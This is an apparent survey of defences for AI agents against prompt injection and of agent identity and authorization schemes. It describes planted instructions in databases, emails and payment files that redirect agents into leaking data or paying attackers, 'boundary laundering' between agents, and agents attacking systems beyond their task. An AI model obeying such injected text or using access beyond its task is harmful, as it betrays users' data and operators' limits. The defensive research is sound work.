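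Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Without attacks, and with its policy checks off, CaMeL completed about 67 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71 per cent with MiMo-v2.5. Turning the checks on cut this to 37.5 per cent with either model. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with the checks on, compared with 5 in 622 runs with them off.

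Few attacks succeeded with the checks off, which suggests that writing the plan first provides most of the protection on these tasks. However, the benchmark makes such protection fairly easy. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 task-attack combinations depend on a tool call or file that the user's own task would never involve. An attack that needs a payment will fail if the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions, because the program contains no payment step. The other 47 combinations are a better test of the labels and policies.

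Even the easier cases are not completely safe. In two runs, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, which again gave the file's author control over the agent's actions. Policy checks, the remaining defence, were off.

### Stronger guarantees and fewer interruptions

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks secret data. The first occurs when a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens, so when the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label. A later step can then send an email that depends on the variable and reveals that the balance is high. The second gap is in the loop that lets the planning model try again after a failure. CaMeL does not track labels in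 this loop, and whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. The successful attacks they describe in their reruns used neither gap.

LLMbda is a small programming language in which every value carries a label. A machine-checked proof shows that changing protected data cannot affect what an outsider observes, apart from whether the program finishes. A program can make exceptions, but it has to state them explicitly. RANDORI, an agent built with LLMbda, tests its program on simulated tools before running it on real ones. The program can endorse certain untrusted data, which means accepting it for use in a sensitive action, but the planning model has to write these endorsements before it sees any outside data.

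With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75 per cent of the banking runs that were not attacked, twice the rate of CaMeL when CaMeL's checks were on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing RANDORI's ability to endorse data stopped this attack but also prevented it from completing some other tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, for example, completion without attacks fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

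The payment file shows a limit of information-flow control. The user let the file determine who would be paid, and labels can't be used to tell a genuine bill from a forged one in the same place. Garby and colleagues report that an attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, where it was considered outside the system's purpose. RANDORI's results are otherwise impressive, but its developers ran the tests themselves, and only on the banking tasks.

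Other 2026 designs enforce similar rules through the type systems of existing programming languages, which can reject unsafe code before it runs. Garby and colleagues report that one of them, TACIT, resisted all but one attack in 1,926 trials across all four AgentDojo settings. Another, TypeGuard, resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack setting, but turning the policies on reduced the number of ordinary tasks it completed from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the policies themselves, not from how any one system enforces them.

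*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons overstate the loss. They set a protected agent working entirely alone against an unprotected one that never has to ask for approval, whereas many real products ask a person before any risky action. Labels can show that some actions are safe to take without asking, so the paper argues for measuring the benefit by how many approvals an agent can skip.

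Their own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and policies, so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

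Fewer approval requests should help, since people who see too many tend to stop reading them. But each endorsement then matters more. A user who endorses the email without noticing a hostile eleventh item also lifts the restriction on that item, whereas a request to approve the item itself might have alerted them.

### Recognising hostile text

Many developers instead try to make the agent recognise and ignore injected instructions. They can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions over text in a document, mark outside text so the model can recognise it, or run a filter that removes suspicious passages before the model reads them. These methods are easier to add to an existing agent than a new planning system, and they also let the agent read a to-do list and act on it.

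Newer models can do well on fixed tests even without extra protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of five models in a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents. Without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, shows how much results depend on the choice of attack. With no defence, 50.4 per cent of the fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 34.7 per cent of the generated ones.

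Adaptive attackers, who keep changing their text in response to a defence, have defeated many defences of this kind. The defences are still worth using, because an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts spends more time and is more likely to be noticed than one who needs a single attempt. They help less where attempts are easy to repeat. Anybody can send the wholesaler another support ticket, so a success rate of 1 or 2 per cent could still be enough for a patient attacker.

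A filter or a well-trained model might also catch an attack that labels cannot stop. In the forged payment file, the only sign of an attack is a suspicious request, such as one with an unfamiliar payee or an odd amount. An operator can therefore use labels to block forbidden flows and a filter to check the flows that the policies have to allow.

### When one agent trusts another's output

Many systems divide a task among several agents, one of which instructs the others. The group can be open to attack even when CaMeL protects each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one queried a database, and one sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction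 to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data, and their plans did not change. The coordinator then sent the summary to the third agent. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the details to the outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data become trusted when they pass from one agent to the next.

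The same problem can arise in other arrangements. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a hierarchy of two or more agents cannot guarantee control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents can freely use one tool's result in a request to another. An agent that reads untrusted data can put it in an instruction to an agent below, or return it to the agent above, which may include it in its next instruction.

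The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The instructions cannot include anything derived from a tool's output. The receiving agent's program can use the data, but its planning model cannot read it. The labels stay attached to the data, so a policy can still apply after the data reaches the receiving agent. In the applicants' case, the third agent would receive an instruction to send the supplied text to Julie, and its planning model would never see the text.

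Averaged over the five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate copies used boundary laundering. In all these tests, the researchers turned off the policies that restrict data, so the results show that outside text could not redirect the agents, but it might still be able to corrupt a summary. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to design CaMeL, so independent tests would be useful.

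On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by about 13 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. An operator that already accepts the reduction from CaMeL therefore has little reason to leave the messages between agents unprotected.

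The protection assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from only one other. OpenAI's test agents in July had no such hierarchy, since any of them could post to the shared message board. The assumption is also hard to meet between companies. If the wholesaler sends labelled records to the analysis service, the wholesaler depends on the service to preserve the labels and should treat whatever the service returns as untrusted.

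Honest agents can also mislead each other through summaries, which Zhou and Zhang note can mix facts with approvals and obscure who gave each one. If a customer's complaint claims that a manager has approved a refund, one agent might report that the refund "has approval", and the next might pay it. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original evidence and recording which decisions that source may influence. The paying agent could then trace the approval to the customer and refuse the payment.

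## How can an agent prove who it is and whose authority it carries?

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to let it log in as the person it works for, or to give it an API key that other programs already use. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly share their own logins with agents, and that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running. It also describes agents that employees run on their own computers with the permissions of their own accounts.

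Suppose the wholesaler's agent logs in to the complaints database with the employee's password and reads 400 complaints at two in the morning. The database's log will show that the employee read them. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion article, points out that such a log may not show whether the employee did this, an agent did it on the employee's behalf, or an agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. If the agent uses a shared API key, the log won't identify the employee either.

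The database also can't hold the agent to the limits the employee intended. It treats both as one principal, so the agent gets all of the employee's rights, and an administrator who wants to stop the agent has to lock the employee out too. Some services let owners restrict an API key to certain operations, so NIST's statement that API keys give broad access and cannot support finer limits is too sweeping. But even a restricted key doesn't show who is using it.

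In a joint guide from May 2026, quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, six national cyber agencies give the example of an agent with too many permissions that acts under an identity the system trusts. The resulting logs look normal, so the operator takes longer to notice the misuse.

### From user consent to a token that identifies the agent

With OAuth, the employee can give the agent a limited token instead of a password. For the complaints database, this usually works as follows:

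1. The agent's software sends the employee's browser to the wholesaler's authorization server, with a request for permission to read complaints.
2. The employee logs in there, sees what the software is asking for, and consents. The agent never receives the password.
3. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the software exchanges it for a token. The software also has to produce a secret that it chose at the start, so someone who intercepts the code cannot use it.
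4. The agent presents the token to the database, which checks who issued it, whether it has expired and whether its scope covers the request.

The token identifies the employee and often the software that requested it. This is enough when one agent works for one person at one service. South considers current OAuth methods adequate for an agent that works inside one company while its user is present. These methods work less well when an agent works unattended, crosses into another company or serves several people at once. For example, if five employees with different permissions share an agent in a chat channel, no widely used protocol determines whose permissions should apply.

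Delegation between agents needs a further step. Suppose the wholesaler's reviewing agent now needs limited access to the database to check the draft's quotations against the original complaints. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a method for this in RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The reviewer sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the employee's authority, and an actor token, which proves that the reviewer is making the request. It also specifies the service and scope of access it needs.

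If the server's rules allow the exchange, it issues a new token that names the employee as the subject and the reviewer as the actor, in a field called "act". The reviewer's entry can contain another entry for the first agent, which records the order in which the authority passed. The database can then log both the employee and the reviewer, and can refuse the reviewer an operation it would allow the employee.

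Under RFC 8693, a service decides on access from the token's main fields and the current actor, and treats previous actors only as information. If the wholesaler wants to withhold records whenever an outside agent has taken part, its authorization server has to enforce that rule before issuing the token. The server also decides whether each exchange should narrow the scope. The standard allows impersonation, in which the new token does not mention the agent, so an operator can comply with RFC 8693 and still have logs that show only the employee.

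Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents can't change once a server has issued it, while an agent's circumstances change as it works. They also consider OAuth a poor fit for long chains of agents, which would need several nested tokens. They propose storing each delegation in a graph of users, agents and resources, which the authorization system checks at every request. For example, an employee could let an agent read her email only while it runs inside the company network. The graph works alongside a company's existing access rules, so the company doesn't have to rewrite them. It suits a single company well because changes take effect at the next check, but an outside service would need access to the graph or have to trust somebody else's answer.

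### Tokens that are hard to reuse

Ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, but two restrictions can make a stolen one less useful.

An audience restriction names the service that should accept the token, and every other service should reject it. Without this restriction, a dishonest employee at the analysis company could take a token the wholesaler's agent had sent there and try it on the complaints database. The restriction does not stop a thief from using the token at the service it names.

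Binding a token to a key protects against theft of the token. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent's software creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's address and type, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks that the signature matches the key identified in the token and that the statement is fresh. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature.

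Binding tokens to keys would have weakened an important part of the Hugging Face attack, because other agents could not have used the user tokens on the agents' message board without also finding the private keys. Binding would have helped less once the agents were running code on Hugging Face's workers, since software that controls a machine can often use the keys stored there. Special hardware can stop an intruder from copying a key, but not from using the hardware to sign with it. A thief who had the issuer's signing key could get around binding by forging a token bound to their own key.

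In its August post, NIST says that DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft from doing harm, for both people and software. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. According to FedScoop, these guidelines for federal agencies and cloud providers emphasise verifying tokens, managing them from issue to expiry and monitoring their use.

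### Identities for running software

Token exchange assumes that the reviewer can prove its identity to the authorization server. If it does this with a password in a configuration file, anyone who reads the file can claim to be the reviewer.

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for giving identities to workloads, or running programs, without a stored password. A common implementation, SPIRE, issues the credentials. An administrator first registers facts that distinguish the reviewer from other programs, such as the account it runs under and the software image it started from. When the reviewer starts, it requests its identity from a SPIRE helper program on the same machine. The reviewer does not need to supply a secret, because the helper gets details about the calling program from the operating system and compares them with the registered facts.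 If they match, the helper supplies a short-lived certificate and private key, which it replaces automatically before they expire.

The certificate contains a name that combines a trust domain, here the wholesaler, and a path, such as "agents/reviewer". Any service that has the trust domain's public keys can verify the certificate. The machine also has to prove its own identity to SPIRE's central server before its helper can obtain identities for the programs on it. The machine can do this with a document signed by the cloud provider.

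SPIFFE identifies a program but not whom it is working for. If the wholesaler runs one copy of its agent software for fifty employees, all fifty sessions may have the same SPIFFE identity, and the service needs an OAuth token to find out which employee is involved. An agent that takes control of a machine can also obtain the identities of the other programs on it, because the helper relies on the machine's operating system to tell them apart.

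Operators also have to decide how long an agent's identity should last. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. A new identity for each task makes logs more precise, and would have let OpenAI's package store keep each test run's files apart. A lasting identity makes it easier to see that the same agent has caused trouble for months. The wholesaler could get both benefits by giving the reviewer a permanent name and adding a separate number for each task.

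### Adding limits at each handover

Token exchange requires the authorization server to take part every time one agent passes authority to another. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues at Google described in 2014, let a holder narrow what a token permits without contacting the server. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. The code is easy to calculate with the key, but it is infeasible to work out the key from the code and the message.

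The complaints database starts with a secret key K, which it shares with nobody, and an identifier for the new token. It computes the first code, s0 = HMAC(K, id). Whoever adds a limit uses the current code as the key for computing the next code, so si = HMAC(s(i−1), limit i). The token contains the identifier, the readable list of limits, and only the latest code.

Suppose the database gives such a token to the employee, who passes a narrower version to the first agent. The first agent passes part of its authority to the reviewer, which needs help from a translation agent with one complaint in German:

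| Handover | Limit added | Code in the new token |
|---|---|---|
| Database to employee | None | s0 = HMAC(K, id) |
| Employee to first agent | Read only complaints about this pump | s1 = HMAC(s0, limit 1) |
| First agent to reviewer | Read only the 12 complaints quoted in the draft | s2 = HMAC(s1, limit 2) |
| Reviewer to translation agent | Read only complaint 7, and only until 17:00 | s3 = HMAC(s2, limit 3) |

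The translation agent presents the identifier, the three limits and s3 to the database. The database uses K to calculate s0, s1, s2 and s3 in turn. If the calculated s3 matches the one in the token, nobody has altered the limits. The database then checks the request against all three limits.

Suppose the translation agent tries to read all 12 complaints. If it deletes limit 3, it has to supply s2, the code that matches the shorter list, but it never received s2 and can't work it out from s3. It can't change "complaint 7" to "complaint 8" either, because it would need s2 to calculate the new code. It can add a fourth line that permits everything, but the request still has to satisfy the first three limits.

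The guarantee applies only to the token that the translation agent received. The reviewer still has its own broader token. If it leaves that token on a shared message board, the translation agent can use it, because a basic macaroon is a bearer token and works for anyone who holds it. A basic macaroon also doesn't identify who added each limit, while token exchange can record this. The reviewer could partly solve both problems by adding a limit that requires the translation agent to prove that it holds a particular key.

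The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that the limits suit the task. It ensures that each token permits no more than the one before it, but the employee might have granted too much at the start, or the first agent might have passed its token on without adding a limit. Hostile text in a complaint could persuade the reviewer to choose the wrong record, and the database would accept the resulting token as valid. The database also can't enforce some limits. It can check a complaint's number or the time of day, but it can't ensure that a record is used "only for quality analysis", because it can't observe what happens to the record afterwards.

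Macaroons work less well between companies. A service needs the secret key K to verify a token, but anyone with K can also make new tokens that carry no limits, so the database's owner would not want to share K with the analysis company. Later designs such as Biscuit use public-key signatures instead, which let another company verify a token without being able to create one.

### What the agent protocols require

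Most developers will use whatever their agent's protocol supports rather than assemble these pieces themselves. The two best-known protocols differ in how much they require.

According to South, the original design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, had no authentication. The November 2025 version of its specification still makes authorization optional. For tool servers that agents reach over the web, it sets rules based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and the server may accept only tokens issued for it. The server also may not forward the agent's token to another service, because that service might mistake the server for the agent, and the service's log would not show that a third party was involved.

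The web rules don't apply to tool servers that run on the user's own computer. These servers get credentials from their local environment, often from settings and configuration files, and coding assistants have leaked passwords from such files.

MCP has also changed how a server identifies the software that contacts it. Earlier versions encouraged dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself and receive a client identity. South calls this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The November 2025 version instead recommends identifying a client by a web address where its developer publishes a description of it. The server can then see which domain hosts the description. This is an improvement, though a program on a user's computer may still be able to present the address of somebody else's client.

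South notes that MCP has not fully standardised how a tool server logs in to the service behind it, such as GitHub, so developers often build their own method. The MCP specification also does not require tokens to be bound to a key. Ibrahim and Li add that OAuth 2.1 protects tokens better than OAuth 2.0 but handles delegation and scope as OAuth 2.0 does, so adopting it doesn't give MCP a way to manage long chains of agents.

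MCP also lets a tool server request more information from the user through the agent's software. NIST warns that a server could use this feature to request the user's password, and the agent could then impersonate the user again. The protocol includes a warning against using the feature for sensitive information, but a dishonest developer can ignore it.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents call other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. The calling agent obtains a credential outside the protocol and sends it with its requests. The receiving agent must authenticate every request, but its operator decides what each caller may do. A publisher can sign its card so that others can detect changes, but the protocol does not require it. The signature shows who published the card,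 but the caller still has to judge whether the agent really has the listed skills.

A2A therefore lets the analysis company confirm that a request came from the wholesaler. The two companies have to agree on how the agent should show that a particular employee asked for the work and set limits on it, because the protocol doesn't specify this.

People working through the IETF have proposed ways to fill some of these gaps. Anyone can submit an internet draft, and a draft has no formal standing until the IETF publishes it as a standard, so developers who adopt one early may have to change their systems later. In 2025, Senarath and Dissanayaka proposed an OAuth extension that would identify the particular agent on the consent screen and in the resulting token, where current practice normally identifies only the application. NIST's August post mentions three efforts that were still under development:

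- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) extends the idea of software identities to requests that pass through several systems.
- Transaction Tokens carry the original user and purpose through a series of internal calls, so that each service can see what started the work.
- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets a company's login system vouch for an employee to another application. The company's administrators can then decide which applications its agents may connect, without a separate consent screen for each one.

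### When the agent belongs to another company

One authorization server can recognise the employee, both agents and the database inside the wholesaler. The analysis company recognises none of them, so it needs somebody to vouch for the agent that has asked it to process customer complaints.

In the simplest arrangement, the wholesaler vouches for its own agents. The agent asks the wholesaler's authorization server for a signed statement addressed to the analysis company's authorization server. It presents the statement to that server and receives a token for the analysis service. Two companies that use SPIFFE can do something similar by exchanging the public keys of their trust domains, so that each can verify the identity of the other's software. Either way, the analysis company must agree in advance to trust the wholesaler and decide which of its claims to accept.

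The signed statement lets the analysis company verify that the wholesaler's server issued it recently, for this recipient, about this employee and this agent. The company can't verify that the employee logged in, that the agent is running the software the wholesaler claims, or that anyone wanted this request. An intruder who controls the wholesaler's authorization server can issue statements that look genuine. The analysis company should therefore limit what the wholesaler as a whole can do on its systems, as well as what each employee or agent can do.

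*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an agent can produce a valid signature after its sponsor's authority has changed, or for a transaction that differs from the one a person approved. The paper's protocol, a product of the company ChainIT, handles payments. It calculates a fingerprint of the exact transaction, including the payee, amount and currency, and issues a credential that works once and only for that fingerprint. It also reserves the money in the budget first, so that two simultaneous requests can't both spend the same allowance.

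This design suits payments well because a few fields describe everything that matters. It is harder to apply to a request to "analyse these complaints", where the main concern may be what the analysis company later does with the records. The paper comes from the company whose architecture it describes, so it is better evidence of the problem than of how well the product solves it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025), an academic paper that preceded the OpenID Foundation white paper, proposes a more general method that uses three tokens. One comes from an existing login provider and identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token links them and records what the user has permitted. The analysis company could check all three without having a login for the employee. It would still have to trust whoever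 issued the agent's token, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the description is true. The paper also proposes translating a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that a computer can enforce and a person can inspect. A mistake in the translation would give the agent a correctly signed token with the wrong limits.

SAGA, a system that Syros and colleagues at Northeastern University described in 2025, puts a central provider between users. If the wholesaler and the analysis company both used SAGA, a first contact would work like this:

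1. Each company registers with the provider and then registers its agents. The analysis company also sets a contact policy, which lists the agents that may contact its own.
2. The wholesaler's agent asks the provider for permission to contact the analysis agent. The provider checks the policy and, if it allows the contact, supplies a one-time key that belongs to the analysis agent.
3. The two agents use this key to establish a shared secret. The analysis agent then issues a token that expires after a set time or number of requests.
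4. The agents communicate directly until the token runs out, after which the wholesaler's agent has to go back to the provider.

The analysis company decides who may contact its agent, and it can stop new contacts by changing its policy. Tokens that its agent has already issued remain a risk until they expire, so the company has to choose between short token lifetimes and fewer requests to the provider. Syros and colleagues tested SAGA on tasks such as scheduling meetings and preparing expense reports, and reported that it added little delay and did not make the agents worse at the tasks.

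However, both companies have to trust the same provider, which is easier to arrange in a research project than among competitors in several countries. SAGA controls which agents may communicate, but not what they tell each other. The wholesaler's agent could have permission to contact the analysis agent and still send it records the employee never meant to disclose. Authenticated delegation addresses that gap better because the request includes the sender's limits. The two proposals could work together, with SAGA controlling which agents may communicate and a delegation token limiting what the agent may do.

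### NIST's identity project

NIST is trying to turn these standards into advice that companies can follow. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. In the paper, the NCCoE asks how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to connect the agent's identity to a person's, and how to manage its keys. It also raises a problem that ordinary permissions handle badly, which is that an employee may be allowed to see each of an agent's sources but not the answer the agent produces by combining them.

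The paper considers MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and OpenID Connect, which adds user logins to OAuth. It also lists one standard for creating and removing accounts across systems and another for detailed access policies. It concentrates on agents inside companies, where the operator can see both the agent and the systems it uses, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase. This makes the project more manageable, but companies will have to wait for guidance on how to treat unfamiliar agents.

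NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to the description of a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and now invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) NIST's August post, which also drew on the comments, warns against relying too much on human approval, as well as against shared logins and long-lived keys.

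On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity that an investigator can trace to whoever launched the agent. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should take part when the stakes are higher. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

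NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles. FedScoop reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration for teams that develop and run software. In November, Galluzzo's session still described the demonstration as planned, and a mid-month copy of the project page listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre eventually intends to publish a practice guide with example systems from its laboratory. Until then, companies have NIST's principles and advice but no design that the centre has built and tested for agents.

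### Can identity make an agent behave?

One objection to all of this work is that a properly identified agent can still do harm. The support agent that mailed one customer's orders to a stranger could have had its own SPIFFE identity, a token bound to its key and a complete record of delegation, and it would have passed every check. A reader commenting on NIST's August post wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

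Long chains of agents make this worse. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a small misunderstanding of the user's intent can spread when each agent accepts any request that doesn't break an explicit rule. They want agents to notice ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a person. Every signature in such a chain could be valid even though the last agent was doing something the user never wanted.

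The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without a verified record of its behaviour. The group wants agents to pass a safety certification, linked to insurance, before they can act in sensitive settings. Certification could help a company choose between agents, but certifying a model alone would be difficult. OpenAI's preliminary tests after the Hugging Face attack suggested that instructions and scaffolding can greatly change how often the same model attacks systems outside its task. A useful certificate would therefore have to cover the whole agent and lapse when the operator changed an important part of it.

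Identity makes other controls possible, which is the better reply to the objection. If the support agent logs in as an employee, the database has to give it everything the employee can see. If it has its own identity, the database can restrict it to the record of the customer whose ticket it is answering, so the hostile ticket fails. An administrator can also suspend the agent without locking anyone else out. SpruceID, a digital identity software company, told NIST that an agent that needs more access should send a request to a person or another authorised agent, and that the request should make sense without the surrounding conversation. An approver can judge the request properly only if it identifies the agent and the person the agent works for.

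When an agent causes harm while acting within its limits, identity mostly helps afterwards, by letting the wholesaler find out which agent sent the order history and who had put it in charge of the inbox. The identity record has to lead to a person or an organisation, because an agent can't pay compensation or answer to a regulator. Blackburn and colleagues similarly treat an agent as a recipient of authority, never a source of it.

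Even a complete record shows only which credentials a service accepted. If an attacker steals the support agent's token and uses the agent's private key, the log will list the wholesaler's agent and the employee it acts for. Investigators will need other evidence to discover that neither was responsible.

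## How can an agent's permissions be limited to its task?

A service that can identify an agent can give it permissions of its own, but somebody still has to decide what those should be. This is difficult because different plans need different permissions, and an agent usually receives its permissions before it chooses a plan.

Suppose the agent could find the pattern of faults in the pump complaints in two ways, each good enough for the report. It could match the complaints to production batches on the wholesaler's own machines, or it could have the outside analysis service group them by their wording. Zhou and Zhang compare two similar plans. Here, each plan would need these permissions:

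| Step | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the data | Read the approved complaints; read serial numbers in the sales table | Read the approved complaints |
| Find the pattern | Run a script in a sandbox | Contact the service, use the wholesaler's account there, and send it the complaints |
| Review the draft | Share the draft with the reviewing agent | Share the draft with the reviewing agent |
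| Deliver the report | Mail the approved text to one contact | Mail the approved text to one contact |

Each list includes permissions that the other lacks. The local plan gives the agent access to more of the wholesaler's records, while the hosted plan discloses customers' complaints to another company, so the wholesaler has to decide which it minds more. If an administrator grants both lists so that the agent can choose, every run will include permissions that the agent doesn't need.

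Agents don't reliably choose a less powerful tool when it would be enough for the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. Agents can also get excess permissions from the software they use. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, and confirmed that 6,590 of them could do more than their tasks required.

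Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent would first get just enough access to find out which plans are possible, such as permission to read a few complaints and see whether they include serial numbers. It would then choose a plan and request any further permissions.

### Rules written in advance

An operator can write one set of rules for every task. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), such rules can limit which tools the agent sees, whether it can use a tool at a step that doesn't need one, which arguments it may give the tool (such as a recipient or an amount), how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a second agent receives. Many developers limit only the list of tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let a developer choose an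 agent's tools but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

People can review fixed rules before the agent starts, and nothing the agent reads will change them. They suit limits that never vary, such as a ban on changing payroll records. They are much harder to write for actions that are right in one task and wrong in another, such as sending an email.

Rules that list forbidden actions are especially weak. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. A language model proposed workarounds for each list, and the researchers ran the workarounds in a sandbox. Depending on the type of workaround, 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of the lists were vulnerable. A list of permitted actions that blocks everything else is safer, because its author doesn't have to predict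 every variant of a dangerous command.

### Rules derived from the request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a prototype from Google that writes new rules for each request:

1. A language model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and information that the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name and a list of email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files.
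2. The model writes a rule for each tool and gives a reason in plain language. For a request to answer urgent work emails, it allowed the agent to send mail only from the user's account, only to addresses at the company, and only with "urgent" in the subject. It blocked deletion entirely.
3. Ordinary code compares each action the agent proposes with these rules. If it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

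A hostile email can't change the rules, because the model that writes them never receives it. The user still has to trust the rules that model writes, the code that enforces them, and the developer's choice of which information to trust. The right choice is not always obvious. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address could contain an instruction.

An agent using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 20 office tasks, five times each. It completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any rules, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed rule against deletion, and none with a fixed ban on all changes.

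The researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. An agent without rules forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail, and the fixed rule against deletion would not have stopped it. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. This small test used one planted message and a model that is now old, so it demonstrates the idea but gives no reliable rate of protection.

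Conseca works poorly when the necessary actions depend on something the agent hasn't read yet. If the employee says "do what my manager's email asks", the model has to write the rules without seeing the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), developed mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, handles such requests by letting the rules change during the task.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes a policy that also allows the agent to read emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow Slack posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward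 the whole inbox to an outsider. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

In Progent, a new policy takes effect without approval if it allows only tool calls that the old policy already allowed. Progent checks this with a solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement holds for every possible value. If the new policy would allow even one new call, a person has to approve it, unless the operator has chosen a setting that approves or refuses such changes automatically.

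This prevents hostile text from adding permissions unnoticed, but it doesn't show which additions are legitimate. The to-do list and the attacker's message both arrive by email, and acting on either requires more permissions. The solver can only report that a change would widen the policy, so the protection depends on whoever approves the change. Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest and that the model has turned it into a suitable initial policy.

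Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on the ASB benchmark. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent.

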